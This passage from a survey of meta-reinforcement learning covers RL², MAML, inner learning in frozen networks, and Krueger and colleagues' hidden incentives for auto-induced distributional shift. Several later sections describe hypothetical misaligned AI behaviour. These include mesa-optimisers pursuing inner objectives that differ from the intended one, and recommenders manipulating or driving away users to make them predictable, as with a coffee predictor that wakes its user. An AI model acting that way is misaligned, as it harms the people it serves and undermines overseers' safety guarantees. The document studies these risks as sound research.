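A harder test used randomly generated tasks with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. In trials of 10 episodes, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2 and the best hand-made method earned 150.2, a margin that Duan and colleagues found surprising. In trials of 100 episodes, the best hand-made method did better, with 1,973.9 to RL²'s 1,913.7. Duan and colleagues suspect that RL² gained in short trials by giving up exploration sooner. Ten episodes are only 100 steps, too few to learn where each of the 50 combinations of state and action leads and what reward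 it gives. Most of the hand-made methods come with guarantees about the very long run, so they explore to gain knowledge that a short trial leaves no time to use. RL² was trained on trials of the same length as those in the test.

### The maze and the forgotten target

The last test was a three-dimensional maze, which the agent saw through a simulated camera. The agent gained 1 point for reaching a target, and lost 0.04 for every step and 0.001 for bumping into a wall. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes of up to 250 steps in each maze, and the target stayed in the same place for both episodes. Duan and colleagues expected the agent to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second.

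It mostly did this on 1,000 new mazes. In small mazes, the average successful run took 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and the second run was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. In larger mazes, which were not used in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8, and the second run was no longer than the first in 71.4% of mazes. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

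Occasionally, though, the agent found the target in the first episode and then searched the maze again in the second as if it had never found it. Duan and colleagues show two such cases and don't say how often they occurred. The second episode was longer than the first in 8.3% of small mazes, but that is only a rough guide to the frequency, since a lucky first episode is hard to match even with a perfect memory.

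The objective favoured remembering the target, and nothing in the method prevented the agent from doing so. Duan and colleagues blame the outer-loop algorithm and expect better ones to help, which fits their bandit results. The discount may have contributed too. At 0.99 per step, 52 steps of searching reduce the weight of rewards in the second episode to about 0.59, almost the same discount that made the unknown option a bad choice in the example above. Whatever the cause, a meta-objective can favour a way of learning that training doesn't reliably produce. When Duan and colleagues ran the agent for five episodes instead of two, it maintained its performance but didn't improve, averaging 43.9 steps in the fifth episode.

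Duan and colleagues judged the network by its scores and its paths through the maze, and left open what learning procedure it had acquired.

### MAML and the value of practice

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which meta-learns only the starting weights $\phi_0$ for ordinary gradient learning. After some practice episodes and a gradient step to the adapted weights $\phi_1$, the agent plays new episodes on the same task, and the outer loop uses these to improve $\phi_0$:

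$$\phi_0 \leftarrow \phi_0+\eta\,\nabla_{\phi_0}\sum_i \hat J_i\big(\phi_1^{\,i}\big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the tasks in a batch, $\hat J_i$ is the estimated return on task $i$, and $\eta$ is the outer step size. Since $\phi_1$ is the result of a gradient step from $\phi_0$, the outer loop has to differentiate through that step.

Finn and colleagues tested this on a point that had to move to an unknown place in a square, and on two simulated robots, a "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", that had to run at an unknown speed or in an unknown direction. The agents adapted well after a single step based on 20 or 40 practice runs, and continued to improve with further steps, although they had been trained only to perform well after the first. A policy trained on all the tasks in the ordinary way adapted much more slowly, and sometimes did worse than one with random weights.

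These tasks required little exploration. The point's reward depended on its distance from the goal, so every step gave some information about the right direction. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that a program could master the cheetah task in a few gradient steps from scratch, and in a footnote they told other researchers to "stop using half-cheetah."

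Their main objection was to how MAML assigned credit. MAML normally scores only the episodes after the update, which makes it a case of $J_{\text{last}}$. Rewards in the practice episodes don't count towards that score, so a learner should be free to use those episodes for whatever teaches it most. But the starting weights affect the final result in two ways: they are where the gradient step starts, and they determine what the agent does during practice, and therefore what data the step uses. MAML's gradient accounted only for the first effect and treated the practice episodes as given.

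With $\bar\tau$ for the practice episodes, $\tau$ for those after the update, and $R(\tau)$ for the return of the latter, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_{\phi_0} J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_{\phi_0}\log\pi_{\phi_1}(\tau)\;+\;R(\tau)\,\nabla_{\phi_0}\log\pi_{\phi_0}(\bar\tau)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the one in MAML. The right-hand term makes a practice episode more likely if good results followed it, regardless of the reward received during it. Stadie and colleagues added the right-hand term, which MAML lacks, and named the result E-MAML.

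In the two-option example, suppose the starting policy tries the unknown option with probability $q$ in one practice episode, and the update always produces the best policy given what the agent observed. The expected reward in the next episode is then 0.76 if the agent tried the unknown option and 0.60 if it didn't, or $0.60+0.16q$ on average. Raising $q$ therefore increases the average reward, but the derivative of 0.16 is in the right-hand term, which MAML's gradient leaves out.

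### Krazy World

Stadie and colleagues made a similar change to RL². In their version, E-RL², some episodes of each trial are for exploration. The network still receives the rewards from these episodes as input, but the outer loop counts them as zero when it adjusts the weights. The meta-objective is therefore the sum of rewards over the later episodes instead of all of them. The same kind of change made the unknown option the better choice when only the last of two episodes counted.

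They tested all four methods in Krazy World, a grid of coloured squares that they designed to make exploration matter. Some squares give a point, some kill the agent, and others block it, make it slide or restore its energy. The meanings of the colours change from task to task, so the agent has to learn them again each time.

E-RL² reached the best final score. E-MAML learned fastest at first, and MAML came close to E-MAML's final score but took much longer. RL² did poorly, and its results varied a lot between runs. Stadie and colleagues found that the RL² agents went to a single goal square and then stopped exploring, although each world could hold several goals and reaching one didn't end the episode.

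The experiment doesn't show whether the objective is responsible for this result. Exploring can lower the reward that RL² is trained to maximise, but a plain sum over several episodes still favours exploration if enough episodes follow. The high variance also suggests that training sometimes just got stuck. Studies from 2019 on looked more closely at tasks in which exploring reduces reward. In a second set of tasks, mazes with a penalty for hitting the walls, both versions of RL² beat both versions of MAML, probably because memory matters more there. E-RL² solved many of the mazes, while MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls.

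The results are fair evidence that the added term and the uncounted episodes help in an environment designed to require them, but weaker evidence about why. E-MAML agents visited more kinds of square than the others did, but Stadie and colleagues call it "an open question" whether the added term works by encouraging exploration. The gap in MAML's gradient was real either way. According to *MAME* (2019), E-MAML was the first attempt to credit the practice episodes for later returns, and ProMP, by Rothfuss and colleagues, then did so more efficiently.

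### Outer loops that stop looking too early

Giving up reward now can be worthwhile over a long horizon but not over a short one. In the example, an outer loop that scored trials of two episodes would train the learner to keep to the known option. If people then used that learner for three episodes at a time, it would earn 1.80 when 1.92 was possible.

Engineers often have to cut the horizon short because the outer loop must run the inner loop thousands of times to judge its settings. If the inner loop is a full training run, letting it finish each time would take too much computation, so the outer loop scores it after a few hundred steps and the engineers hope that the result will hold over many thousands. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that it often doesn't. The paper studied ordinary supervised learning, where a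 network learns from labelled examples, with an outer loop that tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which the weights change.

They began with a toy problem in which the loss to be reduced is

$$\hat{\mathcal L}(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i(\theta_i-c_i)^2$$

Each weight $\theta_i$ has a best value, but the learner receives only a noisy estimate of it, $c_i$, which changes from step to step. The steepness $h_i$ differs greatly between directions, so the loss surface resembles a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Large steps make good progress along the floor but keep throwing the learner up the sides. Smaller steps stop the bouncing and lower the loss at once, but the learner then hardly moves along the floor. A better plan is to take large steps until the learner has come a good way along the floor, and only then start to reduce them.

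An outer loop that optimises only one step ahead never finds that plan, because reducing the step size always lowers the loss fastest. In a problem with 1,000 dimensions, a schedule tuned for a whole run of 250 steps kept the learning rate high for about the first 50 and reached a loss of 4.25. The one-step-ahead schedule ended at 63.86, worse than a fixed learning rate, which reached 42.19. The bias requires both the noise and the uneven steepness. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the one-step-ahead schedule matched the best one.

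Next they tuned the learning rate of a small network that recognised handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss under a schedule tuned for the first 100 steps was more than a thousand times as high as under one tuned for all 20,000. An outer loop that adjusted the rate during training, with a five-step lookahead, also shrank the rate too fast. When the lookahead used a single batch of data, which removed the noise, the rates were instead so large that training became unstable.

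This work doesn't directly concern reinforcement learning, and Wu and colleagues exempt few-shot learning, where the learner only ever takes a few steps and the outer loop can score all of them. The exemption covers RL² and MAML as long as people use them for about as many episodes or steps as they were trained for. It doesn't cover methods that shape a whole training run, which is why Zheng and colleagues, who also cut their calculation short, trained a second network to estimate the reward still to come.

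Wu and colleagues warn that an outer loop can seem to work only because it optimises badly. In some of their early runs, the outer loop optimised its short-horizon score poorly and got stuck at learning rates that happened to be good. Optimising the same score better would have made the network learn worse.

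## 2016 to 2020: a second learning algorithm inside a fixed network

At about the same time as RL², Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind also trained recurrent networks across many tasks and fed them their own last action and reward (*Learning to reinforcement learn*, 2016). Duan and colleagues had mostly used tasks with little structure, such as randomly generated ones, and looked at how well the network scored. Wang and colleagues preferred tasks with a hidden pattern, because the way a network exploits a pattern gives some idea of what learning procedure it has acquired.

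Their outer loop was advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which a network learns to estimate future reward and to favour actions that do better than the estimate. After training, they set the learning rate to zero, cleared the network's memory and gave it new tasks, so that only in-context adaptation could improve its results. When they removed only the previous reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance on the bandit tasks.

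### Learning with frozen weights

The simplest task was a bandit with two arms, each of which paid out with its own random probability. Over 100 pulls, the network lost less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Gittins index. Wang and colleagues plotted only the five best of 100 training configurations, so their curves are better evidence of what such a network can learn than of what it usually learns.

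Next they linked the arms so that the two reward probabilities always added up to 1. A poor result from one arm then suggests that the other is more likely to pay out, which the standard methods don't take into account. Networks trained on linked arms used this information and performed about as well as the Gittins index. On unlinked arms, however, they did worse than networks trained on unlinked arms, probably because they still treated a poor result from one arm as evidence in favour of the other.

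Another task had eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the amount identified the arm that paid 5. A payment of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. The eleventh arm paid 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 expected from a first pull of any other arm. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then use the remaining four pulls on the arm that paid 5. This earns 20.55 on average over five pulls, while trying the other arms one by one until one pays 5 earns 11. Thompson sampling tried the arms one by one even when it was given the true odds.

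The network could also learn differently from the algorithm that had trained it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a bandit whose odds stayed the same in some periods and shifted often in others. The frozen network relied more on recent results when the odds were shifting, as people do in the same task. Its learning rate, estimated from its choices, was orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used to update its weights during training.

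One task came from animal psychology. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. He shuffled the positions after each choice but kept the food with the same object, and after six choices he brought out a new pair. With enough practice, monkeys needed only one try to learn which object in a new pair hid the food. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the task with photographs on a simulated screen. The agent saw the screen as raw pixels and chose a photograph by turning towards it. The successful networks chose correctly from the second try on, even with photographs that had not appeared in training.

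Wang and colleagues had expected this result, but training did not reliably produce it. In 2016, 43% of training runs with the better of two network designs reached top performance, and in 2018 only 14 of 50 networks did.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to tell apart two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner keeps a running score for each action and repeats actions that were followed by reward. A model-based learner also knows where its actions lead and uses that to work out which action is currently best.

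In the 2016 version, every round starts with a choice between action 1 and action 2. Action 1 leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B 25% of the time, and action 2 reverses these odds. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the better state changes from task to task. The odds of reaching each state from each action never change, so a network can learn them during training.

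Suppose a learner takes action 2, lands in state A against the odds, and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits action 2 and tends to repeat it. A model-based learner credits state A, and since action 1 is the better way to get there, it switches. If the learner had no idea beforehand which state was better, the reward makes it 90% likely that A is. In the next round, action 1 therefore brings a reward with probability 0.66 and action 2 with probability 0.34. The two kinds of learner differ only after a rare transition:

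| Last round | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

The trained network's choices fitted the model-based pattern, even though a model-free algorithm had set its weights. Wang and colleagues called this "a surprising effect", at least on the standard interpretation of the task.

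They also doubted the standard reading. Akam and colleagues had pointed out in 2015 that a model-free learner can produce the same choices if its description of the situation contains the right information. If its memory tracks which state has recently led to reward, it can learn by trial and error to take action 1 when that state is A and action 2 when it is B. These two habits are enough to produce the choices without thinking ahead. Wang and colleagues suspected that their own network worked this way.

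In their 2018 experiments, they went further and related each choice to the transitions and rewards of the previous five rounds. The pattern resembled one in rats, which they say rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism. They also analysed one network's reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it got and the reward it expected. A model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variation in these errors and a model-free one for practically none. The network's expectations clearly reflected the structure of the task, but it is harder to tell whether it arrived at them by looking ahead, because a network that had stored a good response to each kind of history would presumably produce similar figures.

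### Three conditions and a theory of the brain

In 2016, Wang and colleagues listed three conditions for a second learning algorithm to appear: a recurrent network whose weights are set by reinforcement learning, a series of related training tasks, and inputs that include the last action and reward. They wrote that under these conditions the algorithm "emerges naturally from the setup rather than being specially engineered".

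In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain meets the same conditions. Under the standard theory, the chemical dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. Yet neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also track recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option, which looks like a second learning system. Wang and colleagues suggested that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it, as their outer loop trained the network. The slow changes in connections would then produce a circuit that learns quickly through its activity alone.

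They supported the idea with six simulations of published experiments. In one, other researchers had suppressed an animal's dopamine activity whenever a particular lever delivered food, and the animal came to like that lever less. The usual explanation is that the missing dopamine changed connections between neurons. Wang and colleagues gave their network the prediction error as an input, froze the weights and artificially lowered the error. The network's preference shifted in much the same way, so a change in activity alone could be enough to shift the preference.

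The simulations were meant to show a broad resemblance, not an exact fit, and a model can resemble the brain for the wrong reasons. But the theory makes testable predictions, such as that disrupting dopamine signals during early training should prevent model-based choices from developing. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites later work by Hattori and colleagues as further experimental support.

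### The hand that adjusted to its cube

OpenAI found the same kind of learning in a robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to turn a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the puzzle, and the network only had to carry them out. All the training took place in simulation. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so they trained the network on many versions of the physics. For instance, cubes varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across, and gravity from about 60% to 140% of normal. A method called automatic domain randomisation made the simulations more varied and difficult as training went on.

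The network had only one task, so Akkaya and colleagues used "meta-learning" in a narrower sense, to mean learning how the current cube and hand respond. They based their approach directly on RL² and predicted that a network that learned this way would get faster as it handled a cube, then slow down for a while if something disturbed it.

To test this, they ran 10,000 simulated attempts at 50 cube flips each and interfered after the 10th and 30th flips. Without interference, the time per flip fell to roughly 4 seconds, about 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. They averaged times over only the attempts that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, difficult simulations would have dropped out early, and even a network that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up.

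- **Wiped memory.** The next flip took much longer, though not as long as the very first, and the times then came down again. The network hardly ever dropped the cube, which was already sitting well in the hand.
- **New physics.** When they changed the simulated physics and left the memory intact, flips also slowed down and then recovered. Drops were more common than after a memory wipe, probably because the network went on for a moment with movements that suited the old physics.
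- **A broken joint.** Failures jumped when a random joint stopped moving, and then gradually became rarer. Even so, the network never did quite as well as in attempts where the joint was broken from the beginning.

Akkaya and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap after a broken joint. The memory may have "locked-in" what it had learned about a working hand, or the network may have had fewer flips to learn about the broken one. Their data are consistent with both.

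Wiping the memory would briefly slow almost any recurrent controller, because it also erases information such as how fast the fingers are moving. Akkaya and colleagues found better evidence that the memory held facts about the physics by training a small separate network to guess from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The guesses were barely better than chance at the start of an attempt, but more than 80% were correct within a few seconds. In a related task with a plain block, accuracy was 68% for a controller trained on the least varied simulations and 83% for one trained on the most varied. The controllers trained on more varied simulations had generally also trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

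They called the learning emergent because they had rewarded the network only for moving the cube, not for identifying its size. On the real hand, the best controller completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten attempts. It also kept working to some extent when the hand wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, and when someone poked the cube with a plush giraffe.

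One fault on the real hand seems to have been a side effect of the learning. After being stuck on a difficult turn for a while, the controller appeared more likely to drop the cube at the next flip. Akkaya and colleagues guess that its memory had lost information about flips after several seconds with a nearly motionless cube. They didn't count the drops, so the pattern is only an impression, but a controller without a memory could not have this kind of fault.

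### The argument of 2020

In 2020 Adam Scholl published notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, one of Wang's co-authors and DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. Botvinick recalled that the effect had seemed almost magical when his group first understood it. He also thought it was unavoidable when reinforcement learning shapes a system's memory over a series of related tasks, which Scholl found alarming.

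He had in mind the mesa-optimiser, a concept that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had introduced a year earlier in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself searches among possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by an objective represented inside it. Training selects such a system for its results, so the inner objective only has to agree with the intended one on the training tasks. A robot chef trained in kitchens where every finished meal went onto a white plate might learn the objective of getting things onto white plates and plan very capably to achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues had described the two meta-learning projects of 2016 as the closest that existing research had come to producing a mesa-optimiser. Scholl went further and read Wang's results as a fairly clear example, and as tentative evidence that future systems would also tend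 to become mesa-optimisers.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the results followed from basic theory. Choosing well in a bandit task requires taking earlier payouts into account, so the best policy depends on history, and reinforcement learning is supposed to find good policies. Anyone who had asked what the best policy looked like would have predicted that the frozen network would explore first and then settle on an arm. Shah was happy to call this a learning algorithm, but he didn't think it should change anyone's mind.

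He also didn't think it was evidence of search. A network can make good choices without searching, since it may have stored a suitable response to every kind of history in its training. Finding out whether it searches would require examining what its weights compute, and Wang and colleagues had mainly studied its behaviour.

Scholl replied that several of Wang's co-authors had published on machine learning before, so their surprise was unlikely to come from ignorance of basic theory. Shah agreed that this counted against his own claim that the result was obvious to specialists, and had no good explanation for the surprise. Scholl also pointed to the two-step task, which neuroscientists had designed to detect planning. He found it hard to imagine Duan's maze runner reaching its target without something that could fairly be called search. Finally, he argued that if the prefrontal cortex is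 an inner learner of this kind, and if it searches, then the most capable general learner known already contains what Hubinger and colleagues had warned about.

The two-step task is weaker support than Scholl took it to be, because Wang and colleagues already suspected a model-free explanation in 2016. The argument from the brain doesn't depend on the network, but it holds only if the theory of the prefrontal cortex is right, and in 2020 that theory rested largely on simulations. What the maze shows depends largely on how broadly one defines "search". Shah observed that if the word covers any ability to learn quickly, then every generally intelligent system produced by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and no experiment can make this more or less likely.

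Another participant pointed out that, whichever definition is used, a system that can still learn while people are using it may later acquire abilities that a safety guarantee relies on it not having.

### Why the training leads to Bayesian behaviour

Ortega, Wang and colleagues had already worked out a more exact form of Shah's argument in a 2019 version of *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2021). They begin with prediction, where the reasoning is easiest to follow.

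Suppose that half of all training coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half land heads 20% of the time. A network sees a few tosses of one coin and has to predict the next, without being told which kind of coin it is. The second toss is heads in 68% of the training sequences that begin with heads. A network that predicts as accurately as possible will therefore give heads a 68% chance after one head and, by the same reasoning, a 76% chance after two.

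Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. After one head, the coin is 80% likely to be one that favours heads, so the chance of another head is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. The network can learn these probabilities from the training sequences without doing this calculation, because sequences that start with heads come mostly from coins that favour heads.

In general, let $P(k)$ be the probability of task $k$, $P(x|k)$ the probability that this task produces the sequence $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the network gives to that sequence. With the usual penalty for prediction errors, the average loss is

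$$-\sum_k P(k)\sum_x P(x|k)\log q(x)\;=\;-\sum_x P(x)\log q(x)$$

where $P(x)=\sum_k P(k)P(x|k)$. The task drops out on the right because the network isn't told which one it faces. The loss is smallest when $q$ equals $P$, and predictions from $P$ are exactly those of a Bayesian who starts with the training probabilities of the tasks and updates on every observation.

Ortega and colleagues extend the approach to actions and rewards, where the ideal is the Bayes-optimal behaviour that Duff and others had studied. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the guarantee holds only if the network is expressive enough and training finds the best possible weights. On Duan's bandit with 50 arms, the network was expressive enough, but training did not find the best weights.

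### Comparing networks with the ideal

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour: ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Each sequence had 20 steps. They trained ten networks per task, and the trained networks' predictions or rewards were almost indistinguishable from the ideal. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

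Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the network, which few others had done. A Bayesian playing a two-armed bandit needs to remember only four numbers, the successes and failures of each arm. They trained one translator from the network's memory to the Bayesian's and another in the opposite direction, then checked whether the translated memory still led to the same outputs. The translation worked very well from network to Bayesian but sometimes failed in the opposite direction, probably because the network stored more than it needed to. To a Bayesian, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are the same record of two heads and one tail, but the network may store them differently because training doesn't reward it for discarding the order.

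The match in memories is weaker evidence than it seems, because the memories of untrained networks were often about as easy to translate. A large random network tends to keep a distinct trace of all its past inputs. The agreement in outputs is more convincing. It supports the view that the network keeps a running summary of the evidence and acts on it, which requires no search among plans. Mikulik and colleagues caution that training may not reach the ideal in harder tasks, and that nobody yet knew much about what it produces instead.

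Neil Rabinowitz had compared how ordinary and meta-trained networks learn in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019). An ordinary network learns a task in stages. When it fits a wavy curve, for example, it gets the broad shape right long before the fine ripples. Rabinowitz found that a meta-trained network facing a new curve learns nearly all of the structure at about the same time, as a Bayesian would. The stages appear only in the outer loop, while the network is still learning how to learn. Mikulik and colleagues saw something similar in their own training runs. A meta-trained learner may therefore have no period in which it has grasped the rough outline of a task but not the details, and engineers used to ordinary networks might be counting on that period to step in.

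### How much of the surprise is left

Shah was right on the main point, that a network with a memory, trained on varied tasks, should keep adapting after its weights are frozen. This prediction came true in both the Harlow result and the speeding up of the robot hand. The sense of magic Botvinick described was the researchers' reaction rather than a property of the network.

The result still shows that a network with fixed weights can keep learning, so a system's behaviour may change after people test it. Wang and colleagues also found a case of unplanned meta-learning in earlier work by Mirowski and colleagues, who had trained agents to find a goal in a maze. The goal stayed in place during each trial but moved between trials. Agents with memory took about 100 steps to reach it the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a network without memory did not improve. Mirowski and colleagues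 had reported this as navigation, and nobody described it as an inner learning algorithm until later.

The theory also doesn't predict what an inner learner will do outside its training tasks. Networks trained on bandits with linked arms misjudged unlinked ones, and the robot hand never fully recovered after a joint broke. A designer could have guessed the first result, but probably not the second.

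Neither the bandit networks nor the hand showed signs of pursuing any objective other than the reward they were trained on. But the experimenters didn't look for other objectives, and good behaviour alone can't rule them out, as Ackley and Littman's organisms showed.

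## 2017 to 2021: short-sighted learners that began to act for later reward

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that when an outer loop was added to a myopic learner, whose discount factor is zero, the learner sometimes began to accept a loss at one step for a larger gain at the next, even though its rewards were unchanged. Designers may wrongly assume that a myopic learner will never make this trade. An earlier workshop version, by Krueger, Maharaj, Legg and colleagues (2019), was titled *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

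### Learners that change their own inputs

A news site might judge its recommender by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing the readers to make them easier to predict. When a learner's own behaviour changes its inputs, Krueger and colleagues call the change auto-induced distributional shift. A University of Cambridge (2019) reading group illustrated the idea with a program that predicts when someone wants coffee. The program learns that the person drinks coffee after getting up, so it makes its prediction come true by waking them whenever they try to sleep in.

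Such shifts aren't always bad. Drivers want a collision alarm to prevent the collisions it predicts, even though this makes its predictions wrong. Trouble arises when designers assume that a learner can't influence its inputs, as most supervised learning theory does, but the learner can influence them and gain by doing so.

Whether a learner will act on an incentive depends on more than the possible gain. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

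Some kinds of reader on the news site may be harder to predict than others. Driving those readers away would make a recommender more accurate, so the incentive to do so is present. It stays hidden if the recommender learns only from whether each click matched its prediction, because that gives it no information about who comes back the next day. An outer loop that compares whole recommenders after a month of use can reveal the incentive, because those that have lost their unpredictable readers score better. Even then, learning which articles drive those readers away may be too difficult, in which case no recommender will pursue the incentive.

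Krueger and colleagues usually prefer to hide an incentive to change people's opinions rather than reward a learner for keeping those opinions fixed, since people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. But a designer may not know that the incentive is present, or that some feature of the algorithm is hiding it. Someone who later replaces that feature for an unrelated reason can then change the learner's behaviour without changing its reward.

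### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments was population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Many learners start in parallel, each with its own weights, its own settings and its own copy of the environment.
2. Each learner trains with its ordinary algorithm for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
3. The outer loop scores every learner. In the two small tests described below, the score was the learner's performance at the last step of the interval only.
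4. Copies of the best 20% of learners, including their weights and settings, replace the worst 20%. In a population of ten, the top two overwrite the bottom two.
5. The outer loop makes small random changes to the settings, such as the learning rate, but leaves the weights alone. The next interval then begins.

Population-based training chooses the settings for a training run and also copies weights from one learner to another many times during the run. Many other tuning methods affect the weights only through the settings they choose. The copying can spread a habit that one learner picked up by chance through the population, even if each learner's own algorithm works against it.

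### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues wanted a test so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed would also pursue it. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here there is only one learner, and it plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

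| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In each row, cooperating earns 1/2 less than defecting. In each column, the reward is 1 higher if the previous move was to cooperate. Cooperating therefore costs 1/2 now and brings 1 at the next step. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. In a formula, the reward at step $t$ is

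$$R_t = I(a_{t-1}=C)-\tfrac12\, I(a_t=C)-\tfrac12$$

where $C$ means cooperate and $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A learner with discount factor $\gamma$ values the later gain at $\gamma$, so cooperating is worthwhile if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. With $\gamma=0$ the later gain counts for nothing, so the learner should always defect. Unusually, the designers want defection here, and a learner that mostly cooperates fails the test.

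The learner receives no information about the state, not even its own last move, and its whole policy is a single number, the probability $p$ of cooperating. It learns by REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. If it kept $p$ constant, its average reward per step would be $p-\tfrac12 p-\tfrac12=\tfrac12(p-1)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Yet REINFORCE with $\gamma=0$ moves the policy in the opposite direction. By the time the learner chooses, its previous move is already settled and adds the same amount to the reward of either choice, so on average it has no effect on the update. What remains is the cost of cooperating:

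$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t)\big]=-\tfrac12\,\nabla p$$

The algorithm therefore lowers $p$ on average at every step and ends with the constant policy that is worst in the long run. This is the correct result if the designer wants a myopic learner.

### What the outer loop changed

Without an outer loop, the learners behaved as intended and almost never settled on cooperation. With population-based training, many of them came to cooperate most of the time. Their discount factor was still zero, and the outer loop never received a sum of rewards over several steps.

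Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners with intervals of different lengths. As they had predicted, cooperation was more common in larger populations and with shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, which the outer loop can then copy. With a shorter interval, the outer loop copies them more often, before REINFORCE has trained them to stop cooperating.

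The outer loop favours learners that cooperate. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns an average of −0.05 per step, while one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.45, so the first is more likely to survive a comparison. Between comparisons, however, the inner loop uses REINFORCE, which pushes both learners towards defection. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the outer loop acts and how fast the inner loop learns, and the outer loop also tunes the learning rate.

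Learners cooperated even with an interval of 1, when the outer loop scored them on a single step, which one would not expect if the outer loop merely had a longer horizon. An appendix describes the start of an example with five learners that always cooperate and have no inner loop. Learner 1 switches to defection and earns 1/2, the highest reward in the group, so a copy of learner 1 replaces learner 2. At the next step, learner 2 also earns 1/2, because the last move in its own environment was to cooperate, while learner 1 earns −1/2.

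Under the reward table, defection dies out, although the appendix describes a repeating cycle. At the third step, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so a cooperator replaces one of the defectors. Two steps later, another cooperator replaces the second. Defection dies out because its benefit lasts for only one step in each environment. In the reverse case, a single cooperator among constant defectors earns −1, the worst possible reward, on its first move, and the outer loop removes it at once. In the experiments, the learners started with different probabilities of cooperating, so some had already cooperated by chance when the outer loop compared them.

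### Two explanations and their controls

Krueger and colleagues proposed two ways an outer loop could reveal the incentive. It might optimise over a longer time-scale than the inner loop, or it might exploit the correlation between a learner's present policy and its previous move. A learner inclined to cooperate now was probably inclined to cooperate one step ago, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. Comparing rewards at a single step then favours cooperative learners, even though cooperating lowers their reward at that step by 1/2. To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues looked for an algorithm that had only one of these properties and could still fail the test.

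To isolate the longer time-scale, they replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, which adjusted the policy to increase the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Learners now cooperated only if $T$ was greater than 1. One reason, based on the reward table, is that constant cooperation earns $T/2-1$ more than constant defection over $T$ steps from the same starting state. This is a loss of 1/2 for one step, no difference for two steps, and a gain of 4 for ten. The result showed that an ordinary policy-gradient method can also reveal the incentive when used as the outer loop.

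To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero. This learner estimates the value of each action as the average of all the rewards that have followed it. It takes the action with the higher estimate, but explores with a 10% probability. In the main experiment, three of five learners cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

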